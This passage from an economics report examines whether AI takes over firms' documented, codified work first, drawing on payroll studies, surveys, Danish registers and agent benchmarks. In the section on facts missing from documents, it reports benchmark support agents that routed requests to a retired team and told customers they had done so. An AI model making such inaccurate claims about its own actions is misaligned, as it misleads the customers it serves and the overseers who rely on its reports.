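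Authorising drug refills and giving pharmacies prescription information is one of the missing tasks. Eloundou and colleagues rated it fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude doing it. They list several things that can hold back a feasible task, including legal limits, a need for particular software and a requirement that a person check the result, but don't say which apply here. Law and liability are the more likely reasons, because a licensed professional normally has to authorise the refill and is responsible for mistakes. Missing records are an unlikely reason, since pharmacies and clinics already keep prescriptions in databases and follow strict procedures. Claude usage data would also miss any refills that another company's model handles.

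Comparing pharmacies could show whether the law or poor records delay the use of AI for refills. A legal barrier would hold back every pharmacy under the same law, however good its records, while poor records would hold back only the pharmacies that have them. If the law is the reason, refills are highly codified, highly exposed work that pharmacies hand to AI late, which neither hypothesis predicts.

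Workers tend to blame AI's limits on missing context instead. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, linking their answers to their usage, and asked what share of their work AI could already do on its own. People with at least 15 years of experience gave a figure about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named tasks that need judgement and awareness of the situation. This is what we would expect if experienced workers rely on more unwritten knowledge, though their answers may also reflect what they would like to believe.

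The gap between feasible and observed use may help explain why Massenkoff and McCrory found so little effect on employment. Since late 2022, unemployment among workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs had not risen systematically relative to workers with no exposure. Their method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a fall that was only just statistically significant.

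### What firms say is in the way

Firms can also report directly what blocks them. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* draws on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders at American companies, conducted with a research firm in late 2025. Anthropic sells agents, so it had an interest in presenting the obstacles as ones customers can overcome.

| Obstacle to using agents | Share of respondents |
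|---|---|
| Integration with existing systems | 46% |
| Implementation costs | 43% |
| Data access and quality | 42% |
| Change management | 39% |

The first and third rows correspond to software and records, so the answers broadly suggest that both matter. With about 500 respondents, each figure could be off by about four points either way, so the ranking of the first three is unreliable. Technical leaders also see technical obstacles more clearly than a lawyer or clerk would. The results don't show whether the firms that complained about their data adopted agents later than the others, as the thesis requires.

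In the survey, 86 per cent of the firms used coding agents on software that they run or sell. Across all kinds of work, 57 per cent used agents for multi-stage processes, but only 16 per cent used them for processes that cross teams or departments. Processes that cross departments draw on several sets of records and several people's memories, but they are also harder for an agent and easier for someone to block.

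The firms that get the most from AI may be changing the work instead of automating it as it stands. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, as Bresnahan and colleagues found for computers. Existing documentation would help less with work that a firm is about to redesign.

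Anthropic is an extreme case because it has reorganised its work around agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that code per person rose as agents spread, but so did sales per salesperson and the number of contracts the company processed. Demand for Claude could account for some of the extra sales and contracts. By August 2026, the agents employees worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week, so employees began building tools to monitor the agents' work.

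## Has employment fallen first where work is codified?

If firms hand codified tasks to AI first, employment should eventually weaken first in the jobs made up of those tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory found little sign of this in unemployment figures. Payroll records can reveal smaller changes because they show how many people of each age a firm employs in each job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised in August 2026, is the most detailed payroll study. It uses records from ADP, which provides payroll services to firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers.

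### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues track the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They rank occupations by the β score of Eloundou and colleagues and divide them into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group, which is a mild slowdown at most. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (89/110 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the other jobs. The gap was 15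 per cent in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent, much like that of workers their age in other jobs.

Most of the shortfall comes from slower hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, but firms hired fewer of them. In the invoice example, Firm A leaves a junior post empty instead of dismissing its clerk. Base pay barely changed with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

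The losses also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automation or augmentation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this data to score each occupation on both, and on its overall use of Claude. With all three scores in one regression, an occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 per cent less growth in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds. The figure was 4 per cent for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Higher augmentation scores were associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. This is the closest the payroll evidence comes to measuring the handover of work to AI, but the scores reflect how people across an occupation use one chatbot, not how the firms in the sample use AI.

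### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes tacit knowledge more valuable. The model in *Practice Makes Perfect* implies much the same. To test this, they scored how much each job relies on each kind of knowledge.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their scoring in two ways that don't quite match. In the main text, they base the codified score on the formal education a job requires and the tacit score on required experience and on-the-job training, with some other job characteristics added to each. In the appendix, they report that a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rated ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10, once for codified knowledge and once for tacit knowledge. The instructions gave mathematics, law, medicine and programming as examples of codified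 knowledge, and coaching, negotiation and repairing machines as examples of tacit knowledge. The researchers then averaged the ratings by occupation and split occupations into high and low on each scale.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Among older workers, it grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. After controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for older workers holds, but the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant. The codified-knowledge score may therefore add little information beyond a job's educational requirements.

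This codified knowledge is mostly book learning, not a firm's documented process. ADP has one description for each job title, so Firm A's clerk and Maria would get the same score. A cook in a fast-food chain would probably score low because nobody learns the job through formal education, even though the chain's manual sets out every step. The instructions to GPT-5.4-mini include a few activities closer to a firm's own documentation, such as recording information and checking work against written standards, but these describe what a job involves, not whether a particular employer has written anything down.

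The result therefore supports a related thesis, that AI competes first with what people learn from texts. It does not test whether firms with documented processes cut jobs earlier than firms without them. The comparison also does not hold exposure to AI constant. Language models can often help with jobs that rely on book learning, so the codified score may largely repeat the finding about exposure.

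Another of the study's results may be more relevant to documented processes. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, young workers' employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. Bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks are highly exposed, mostly don't need a degree, and follow their employer's procedures more than any textbook. This employment pattern fits the codification thesis, but it would also occur if exposure alone mattered.

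### Does experience protect a job?

If unwritten knowledge protects jobs, measures of exposure should account for it. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scores it separately. Three language models rated about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four things: how much people differ in their ability to do the task, how much data about it exists, how much tacit knowledge it needs, and how large an advantage the human brain has over neural networks. A task's exposure is the simple average of the four. Management, science and engineering jobs scored as most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as least. Across occupations, the index correlates at 0.72 with that of Eloundou and colleagues.

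The tacit-knowledge score tends to be low when the other three are high. Schaal describes its link with wages as positive in some places and negative in others. The most likely explanation is that a high score means a task needs *little* tacit knowledge, because the formula adds it to three scores that are higher for tasks that are easier to automate. Well-paid jobs would then need more tacit knowledge and so have lower scores.

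On that reading, the jobs that look easiest to automate on the other three counts also depend most on experience. A management task that scored 2 on each of those counts and 0 on tacit knowledge would average 1.5 and rank as highly exposed. Averaging assumes that plentiful data can make up for AI's lack of tacit knowledge. But if AI can't do the task at all without knowledge nobody has written down, the task belongs at the bottom of the ranking. Job losses could help to show which is right, but Schaal did not test whether occupations that need more tacit knowledge have lost fewer jobs.

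Valdes-Bobes did test whether experience goes with less automation, though again without using job losses. In a preliminary paper, *AI's Dual Impact on Labor Markets* (2025), he built an automation score for 738 occupations from records of how people used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. As he expected, occupations that require more education scored much higher. He expected occupations that require more experience and on-the-job training to score lower, but they scored slightly higher, by about 8 points per standard deviation of required experience and training, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. The paper's standard errors are far too small because it reaches 107,901 observations by repeating each occupation's score across industries and cities, which adds no information about the score.

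Valdes-Bobes suggests that much modern experience consists of routines that someone could write down. Maria's experience would be an example, yet all of these measures would count it as tacit knowledge. A measure based on required experience can't separate knowledge that nobody can write down from knowledge that people could write down but haven't.

### Is AI the cause?

Much of the dispute over the payroll results is about what else could have caused them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most and least exposed groups of occupations, then control for other occupational characteristics, one at a time and together. The table gives results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms present in the data since 2018.

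| Characteristic held fixed | Gap in employment growth since November 2022 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for rising interest rates, which many people blame for the weak graduate job market, doesn't change the gap, but controlling for education halves it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, since AI replaces what people learn in formal education. Controlling for it would then remove some of AI's effect. If graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is the better one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range. The same ambiguity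 affects their codified-knowledge result, which disappears after controlling for education.

Employment in exposed and unexposed jobs was also diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell. Some of the later decline could be the end of that boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that relative employment in exposed jobs had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then fell about another 17 points. That addresses the boom, but their data begin in 2018, so they can't show whether exposed jobs were already slowly declining before then.

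The timing is less clear than the headline figure suggests. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a February note by the same economists, compares young workers in different jobs at the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole firm. On this comparison the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. These within-firm estimates have since become less stable. The first version of the study put the relative decline in the most exposed group at about 11 per cent. The same rules applied to the newer, cleaned-up data give a decline of about 5 per cent, which is not statistically significant, and about 12 per cent in the second most exposed group. If exposure were driving the losses in a simple way, the most exposed group should have lost the most.

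National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind employment in the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP records, but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The results differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs fell behind by 7 points at ADP's firms but pulled ahead by 25 points nationally. Finance and professional firms employ about a third of the young workers in the ADP sample but only about a fifth nationally, so the sample overweights the industries with the largest gap.

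Part of the difference may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau revised its population weights for 2024. Ignoring the weights widens the national gap from 2 to 5 points, still much less than 13 points. The estimated 19 per cent shortfall is therefore probably too high for the United States as a whole, though the fall in junior office jobs at professional and financial firms looks real.

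### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

ADP's records don't show which employers use AI, but Danish data do. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations such as accountancy, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation, then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT came out.

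Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect on earnings and hours was zero, and the estimates rule out changes of more than 2 per cent. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than non-users without such encouragement, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce jobs for young workers any more than other workplaces did, even when they also provided company chatbots and training. If employers were replacing junior staff with chatbots, the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use should have cut more of these jobs.

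The work itself did change. About 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with about 8 per cent at workplaces that did nothing to promote it.

AI could still have contributed to the decline without this comparison showing it. Firms might have stopped hiring juniors because they expected to use AI later, whether or not they had started. Adopters might also have taken staff or customers from other firms, which would affect both sides of the comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 per cent share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and that almost no non-users thought AI had affected their pay. This answers the concern well for the occupations as a whole, but less well for workers in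 their early twenties, whose losses could be hidden in a stable total. The contrast between workplaces is also less clear because about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots even where their employer did nothing to promote them.

The main limitation for the codification thesis is that encouraging chatbot use mostly measures augmentation. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before agents became common. They are good evidence that giving people chatbots does not quickly eliminate jobs, but they provide little evidence about the effects of handing whole tasks to AI.

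### Other studies of firms that use AI

Results from other firm-level studies conflict. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review, describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment at American firms that adopted AI, mainly because hiring slowed. That study identifies adopters from their job advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements capture the use of everyday tools such as chatbots. The review also cites Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), who found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. That decline began before ChatGPT was released and, unlike the payroll records, shows no particular harm to juniors.

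In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years. Executives expected it to cut jobs by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5 per cent. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that larger companies expected to cut routine clerical posts more than smaller ones did. If the codification thesis is right, the first losses should come at large firms with documented clerical work. But these cuts are only planned, and company size alone could explain the difference.

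Some substitution may not appear in payrolls at all. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and found firms replacing workers hired through online marketplaces with AI. Firms hiring this way usually have to describe the job and the result they want in writing, so the work already has a specification. This may be a better example of codification leading to job losses than anything in the payroll data, though freelance work such as writing and design also tends to be highly exposed to AI.

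*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, which covers 2010 to 2023, found that demand for labour fell in tasks that were more exposed to AI, while overall employment changed little. Higher average exposure reduced demand for an occupation's workers, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks offset some of the loss, because people could move their effort to the remaining tasks. For example, two jobs with ten equal tasks have the same average exposure if AI can do three tasks completely and none of the rest in the first job, and 30 per cent of every task in the second. The first worker can hand over three tasks and concentrate on the other seven, which should protect that job better. Patchy documentation might have a similar effect. If a firm has written rules for matching invoices but not for settling disputes, AI could take over the matching while the firm's clerk moves to disputes.

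Comparing adopters with other firms seems the obvious way to settle these disputes, but it has problems of its own. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) warn of four, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues:

- Firms choose whether to adopt. A growing firm may buy AI and hire people at the same time, which would make AI look good for jobs.
- Measures of adoption are poor. A firm that pays no AI company may have staff who use free chatbots every day.
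- Firms may act in anticipation, by freezing junior hiring a year before they buy anything.
- Effects can spread through the market. If an adopter takes customers from a rival, the rival loses the jobs.

The last two problems would matter even more in a study of documentation. Suppose Firm A automates its invoices, cuts its prices and wins business from Firm B, which then leaves Maria's post empty when she retires. The job disappears at the firm with no written rules, so a simple comparison of the two firms would make documentation appear to protect employment.

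### Who could link documentation to job losses?

A direct test would need data on how far each firm had codified a given kind of work before ChatGPT, whether it has since handed that work to AI, and how many people of each age it employs to do it. If the thesis is right, hiring of young accounts clerks, for example, should have fallen earlier at firms that had already documented their invoice work. The data should go back well before 2022, because a firm with good software may have stopped hiring junior clerks years ago.

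None of the studies described here has all three. ADP has monthly employment by occupation and age, but researchers can't match its firms to outside data on AI use or software because ADP makes the firms anonymous. The Census Bureau has its 2018 survey of firms' digital records, and one of its researchers has used government employment data to study young workers' hiring. Those data cover age and industry but not occupation, so they can't separate a firm's accounts clerks from its warehouse staff. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, also lists the need for better data on firms' AI adoption and on how tasks have changed among the main gaps in the evidence.

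Denmark comes closest to having the data needed for this test. Its registers record every employee's occupation, hours and earnings each month from 2008, and Humlum and Vestergaard have linked them to a survey of AI use. The test proposed earlier was whether firms' software in 2019 predicts their later AI use. A researcher could add the official data on firms' software and test whether software in 2019 also predicts later junior hiring in one occupation at firms of similar size.

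That would test software adoption, and perhaps digital record-keeping, but not process standardisation, because the software surveys don't cover whether a firm has written procedures. Certificates under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, might be a rough measure of standardisation, since auditors check a certified firm's documented processes and the certificates are dated. But a certificate covers a firm's quality system, not specifically its invoice desk, and as Xerox found, the manual may not describe how people do the work.

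## Can AI remove the need for prior codification?

A test based on a firm's software in 2019, or on an old quality certificate, assumes that firms document their work before they automate it. Language models may have made that assumption outdated. To automate Firm B's invoices in 1990, a programmer would have had to learn Maria's rules and write out each one. A language model can instead read her emails, transcribe her phone calls, infer how she decides and draft the rules itself. If this is cheap and reliable, Firm A's manual gives it little advantage, and the order in which AI takes over tasks will depend mostly on what models do well.

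In the earlier payback example, account planning overtook claims triage once the cost of codifying a task fell to about a sixteenth of its starting value. The objection is that AI can make codification that cheap.

### Learning from the best workers

The best evidence for the objection comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. The best workers asked more questions before offering a solution, but nobody wrote this down as a rule for the AI. The system, which used GPT-3, learned from past chats labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. Its developer gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The system then suggested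 replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

Workers got access at different times, mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter, because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget was limited. The study could therefore compare workers who had the AI with colleagues who didn't have it yet:

chats resolved per hour = worker effect + month effect + experience effect + *β* × (1 if the worker has the AI, 0 otherwise)

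The worker effect controls for lasting differences between people, and the month effect for events that affect everyone, such as tax season. The estimate of *β* was 0.30 chats an hour, a 15 per cent gain on the average of 1.97 that workers resolved before they got the AI. Without the worker and experience effects, the estimate was 0.47, partly because the workers who got access were already faster. Managers chose who went first, but a pilot that gave the AI to about 25 workers at random found similar gains.

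The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth did not become measurably faster and their quality fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the AI did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no AI. Weaker workers also began to write more like stronger ones. During AI outages, workers who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. Weaker workers seem to have picked up, through the model, know-how that the best workers had never put into words.

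This supports half of the objection. The company did not need a written account of good practice, but it already had complete records of its chats and their outcomes. The system made no suggestions on topics with too few past chats. It saved the most time, 14 per cent, on moderately rare problems, which workers seldom saw but which appeared often enough in past chats for the system to learn them. It saved about 10 per cent on the most common problems and 11 per cent on the rarest. If the workers had solved problems by phone without recording the calls, the system would have had nothing to learn from.

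### Can AI write the missing manual?

The support system's know-how stayed inside the model, where nobody could read or correct it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, had a language model write such know-how down. They gave GPT-4o records of maths tutoring and asked it to set out the steps behind the experts' decisions. Each record showed a child's mistake, a novice's reply and an expert's reply. They gave the resulting guidance to people who had never tutored maths, and compared how they replied to new mistakes with how people given other guidance or none replied. The final sample was 456 people in five groups.

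Novices came closer to the experts with guidance that the model drew from the conversations than with a three-step method that researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors. The result fits Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. The study measured the quality of written replies, with GPT-4o as the main judge, so it doesn't show whether children learned more. The records were also unusually good because earlier researchers had asked experts how they would answer each mistake, which few firms do for their own staff.

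When a model has no such examples, the results are mixed. As described earlier, agents that wrote their own procedures before starting a task did worse than agents with none. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to procedures that were confidently wrong and partly to agents spending effort on writing them instead of on the task. In finance, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) also found that untested procedures written by agents did worse than ones people had tested beforehand, though a follow-up found a small gain over having none. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, procedures written by AI often beat handcrafted ones.

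The best results come from AI that can test the procedures it writes. The system in *Skill∞* (2026) tries a procedure on a task, looks at what failed and accepts a correction only if the next run makes progress on that failure. It passed 60.7 per cent of the tests in SkillsBench, more than agents using procedures written by people did. A firm could use this method only where it can tell whether a run succeeded, which is much easier for invoices than for account plans.

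### Reading ten thousand documents

Many firms have the information but not in usable form. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can organize it. An AI builder received more than 10,000 internal documents and chats from a fictional airline, with 21 customer-support rules scattered among old drafts and unrelated messages. It had at most 90 minutes to turn the rules into a support agent. The rules then changed five times, and the builder had to update the agent without being told what was new.

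When a rule had changed, agents using the builder's rewritten notes passed between 46 and 55 per cent of the test cases. Agents that searched the original documents passed between 34 and 45 per cent, probably because the old versions were still there and misled them. A clean set of rules therefore still helps, but AI can write it. The builders' computing costs were small, totalling less than a dollar for one smaller fictional company.

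Even the best designs failed more than two-fifths of the cases. In most failures, the support agent had the rule but applied it wrongly or didn't ask the customer for an important detail. All the support agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a stronger model might do better.

An agent that searches a firm's documents may not find every rule it needs. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes a purchasing test in which an agent without company knowledge often raised requests that broke the rules. An agent that could search policy documents did much better, but when an employee asked for notebooks, it missed the rule that every purchase needs a cost centre, because the finance policy containing that rule doesn't mention notebooks. With a curated store of the company's rules, GPT-4.1 scored 88 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 per cent.

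### Screens and interviews

Agents that work through ordinary screens also reduce the need for integration, but they help most with tasks that involve one case at a time. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) asked agents 27 questions about a fictional company, such as what share of its customers in each size class had an open urgent support ticket. With access to the same APIs in both cases, GPT-6 Astra answered 8 correctly when it had to read the records itself and 24 when it could write a program to read them. An agent that reads thousands of records on a screen would probably struggle too, so software that lets a program fetch records in bulk remains an advantage.

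AI can ask people for information they know but haven't written down. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an agent that documents a firm's data tables. It starts with only a table's name and column headings, asks employees what they mean, and goes to junior staff first to avoid bothering their superiors. Its developers tested it in simulated organisations, so the test can't show how often real employees would give wrong answers or be too busy or unwilling to answer.

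### Firms with nothing to document

A start-up can avoid the need for prior codification by designing its work around AI from the beginning. Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) compared such firms with other start-ups of the same industry and age. The AI-native firms had 25 per cent fewer staff, and their shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15 per cent lower. Investors still valued them about as highly as the other start-ups. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the sample included nearly 2,900 start-ups from the accelerator Y Combinator and tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies.

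Kim and Koning found that building AI into the product was a main way these firms stayed small. Meyer, in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, reports that firms whose job advertisements mentioned AI tools were hardly any smaller than others. One of the paper's examples, FazeShift, has ten employees and handles invoicing, collections and payment matching for large customers. If Firm B hired a company like that, Maria's work could move to AI even though Firm B had never documented it. This is probably the most serious challenge to the thesis, because the old firm's preparation would not matter.

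However, these firms still rely on codification. Their work runs through software from the first day, and the product can log every request and result. FazeShift also needs its customers' invoices and payment data, and has to learn their exceptions. Similar valuations also don't prove that smaller teams produce as much, because investors were enthusiastic about AI in these years.

Having no old processes doesn't make it obvious where to use AI, either. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a field experiment that gave some of 515 fast-growing start-ups information about how other firms had reorganised around AI. The start-ups that received it found 44 per cent more uses for AI. They had lacked ideas about where AI would help, and a manual of existing procedures would not have supplied them.

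### Facts that the documents leave out

AI can tidy up scattered rules much more easily than it can supply missing ones. In another part of their test, Devanathan and colleagues gave builders several versions of the same company's documents and tested the resulting agents on the same 67 support cases. Deleting decisive clauses from two rules lowered the pass rate by a median of 15 percentage points. One of the missing clauses named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The agents should have left the field blank or asked a person, but those from six of the seven builders failed every audit-log export case. They sent the requests to a team named only in a retired note, and told customers they had done so.

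Contradictory documents did little harm because the outdated pages carried dates or labels such as "draft". Real firms often have undated pages that contradict each other, which the benchmark did not test.

Gruenbaum and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the documents leave out the fact that matters and the obvious record is misleading. For example, a contract shows a service credit of zero, but a salesperson promised the customer a credit on a recorded call. To answer correctly, an agent must find the promise and apply it to the customer's support tickets. The table shows results for agents that could run code. The two sets of questions differ, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

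| Model | Correct answers when the question or a document states every rule (of 27) | Correct answers when a needed fact is missing from the documents (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 |

The best agent found facts that someone had stated on a call in all 12 attempts. The hardest questions required choosing between similar records using only dates, such as identifying which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. On two such questions, the agents together were right once in 72 attempts. The company was fictional, and nobody has measured how well a person would do. Better models may well close much of this gap, but only because the clues were in the data, whereas Maria settled her exceptions on calls that nobody recorded.

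Complete instructions don't guarantee good work either. In SkillsBench, adding expert-written procedures raised the pass rate on office tasks from 40.5 to 53.0 per cent. Another test used procedures written by experts in fields such as healthcare and logistics, and two Claude models from 2025 completed 72.4 and 63.3 per cent of its tasks. *One Step at a Time* (2026) suggests that the instructions were not specific enough.

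Some know-how may be impossible to write down. Serôdio's *Is AI the new breadwinner?* gives the example of chip makers that copy a process to a new factory with identical equipment and written procedures. The share of chips that work can still be much lower at the new factory, sometimes by tens of percentage points, until its engineers learn to recognise the patterns that signal a fault. A model might learn those patterns from defect data, as the support system learned from chats, but only if the factory records both the defects and their causes.

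### Will workers share what they know?

Turning know-how into records often depends on the people who have it, and they may have good reasons to refuse. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, gave 61 professionals a realistic exercise from their own field, such as negotiating a discount above their approval limit. A language model then turned their answers, reasoning and conversations with simulated colleagues into a reusable skill. The researchers told each participant, at random, that either AI systems or other professionals would reuse the material, then asked them to decide whether to let a company use it.

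People were less willing to let AI reuse their expertise, and they mentioned losing control and being replaced. Those who did agree shared their conversations less often than their finished work or written reasoning. The customer-support system learned from conversations, so workers may be most reluctant to share the most useful records. The experiment was small and used an imaginary company. People with a real employer and a job at stake might be more reluctant, or they might feel unable to refuse.

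Firms don't always need consent, since many already record customer calls and chats. But collecting more data can cause conflict. Meta employees, for example, objected to the company tracking their keystrokes and clicks for AI training. Workers can also contribute less without refusing. In the customer-support study, top performers gained almost nothing from the AI, yet they followed its suggestions more often over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if the best workers contribute fewer original solutions, later versions of the system may learn less from them. They found no such decline during the study.

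Recognition might help. Song and colleagues found that people expected to be more willing to share with AI if they received credit and kept control, though some preferred to remain anonymous. Even with credit and control, someone in Maria's position would still be teaching a system that could do her job.

### Rules, software and records

AI greatly reduces the work of writing rules, which weakens the case for standardising processes before automating them. A firm with good records can have AI draft a procedure, test it on old cases and rewrite it when things change. People still have to decide what the records don't settle, such as which of two conflicting rules applies or what to do in a case that has never come up.

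Cheaper rules may not mean less work on rules, though. In the simplest version of *No Last Mile*, the share of all labour that goes into codifying work settles at

share = *γδ* / (*γδ* + (1 − *α*)(*r* + *δ*)),

where *γ* is the percentage by which output rises when the codified stock grows by 1 per cent, *δ* is again the rate at which the stock goes out of date, *r* is the discount rate and *α* is capital's share of output. If *γ* is 0.05, *δ* is 0.15, *r* is 0.05 and *α* is a third, the share is 5.3 per cent. The amount that one person can codify does not appear in the formula. If AI doubles it, firms in the model end up with twice as much codified knowledge and the same number of people working on it. This result depends on the form the paper assumes for production, and the model leaves out AI that codifies work without people.

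AI lowers the cost of software adoption less evenly, because the work still has to pass through some system that an agent can reach.

AI still depends on digital record-keeping more than on any other part of codification. It can interpret messy records and create new ones by transcribing calls or interviewing staff, but it can't recover a decision that left no trace. A firm that starts recording today also has to wait for enough cases to build up. Suppose Firm B pays 200 invoices a month and one kind of dispute arises once in 500 invoices. The chance that its records contain at least one example after *n* invoices is 1 − (1 − 1/500)^*n*, which is 33 per cent after one month, 91 per cent after six and 99 per cent after a year. Firm A has years of logged overrides, so it could start at once.

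## How should codification change forecasts of disruption?

A forecast for a whole industry has to add up delays like Firm B's across thousands of firms. Forecasts based on exposure alone leave out these delays because they assume that firms adopt AI once it can do the task at a good price, which gives every firm the same adoption date.

### One task, many firms

The payback formula shows how much the delays could matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI could save each firm $0.8 million a year on some task, integration costs $0.2 million, and firms approve any project that pays back within a year. A forecaster who ignores the cost of codification would calculate a payback time of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 years and predict that every firm adopts immediately.

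Now suppose that codifying the task from nothing costs 3 million, and that firms are spread evenly between having codified none of it and all of it. A firm adopts when *C*(1 − *k*) + 0.2 is at most 0.8, which means that its remaining codification can cost no more than 0.6 million. The share of firms that adopt is therefore

share adopting = (*S* − *F*) / *C* = 0.6 / *C*, up to a maximum of 100 per cent.

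At the start, the fifth of firms that have already codified at least 80 per cent of the task automate it. The others wait until *C* falls.

| Share of firms adopting (%) | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *C* falls 30% a year | 20 | 29 | 41 | 58 | 83 | 100 |
| *C* falls 60% a year | 20 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
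| *C* falls 30% a year, and no firm starts more than half codified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 67 | 100 |

How long adoption takes depends on how fast the cost of codification, *C*, falls. The last firm adopts when *C* reaches 0.6 million, a fifth of its starting value. That takes 31 years if *C* falls by 5 per cent a year, about four and a half if it falls by 30 per cent, and less than two if it falls by 60 per cent.

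In the bottom row, three consecutive annual surveys would show no adoption, and then every firm would adopt within three years. A forecast based on those early surveys would be badly wrong. This industry also reaches full adoption in the same year as the better-documented one in the second row, so low adoption today needn't mean low adoption in five years.

Exposure still matters. If the task saved only 0.4 million a year and *C* fell by 30 per cent a year, 7 per cent of firms would adopt at the start and the last would adopt in year 8. If it saved less than 0.2 million a year, no firm would ever adopt, because integration alone would take more than a year to pay back.

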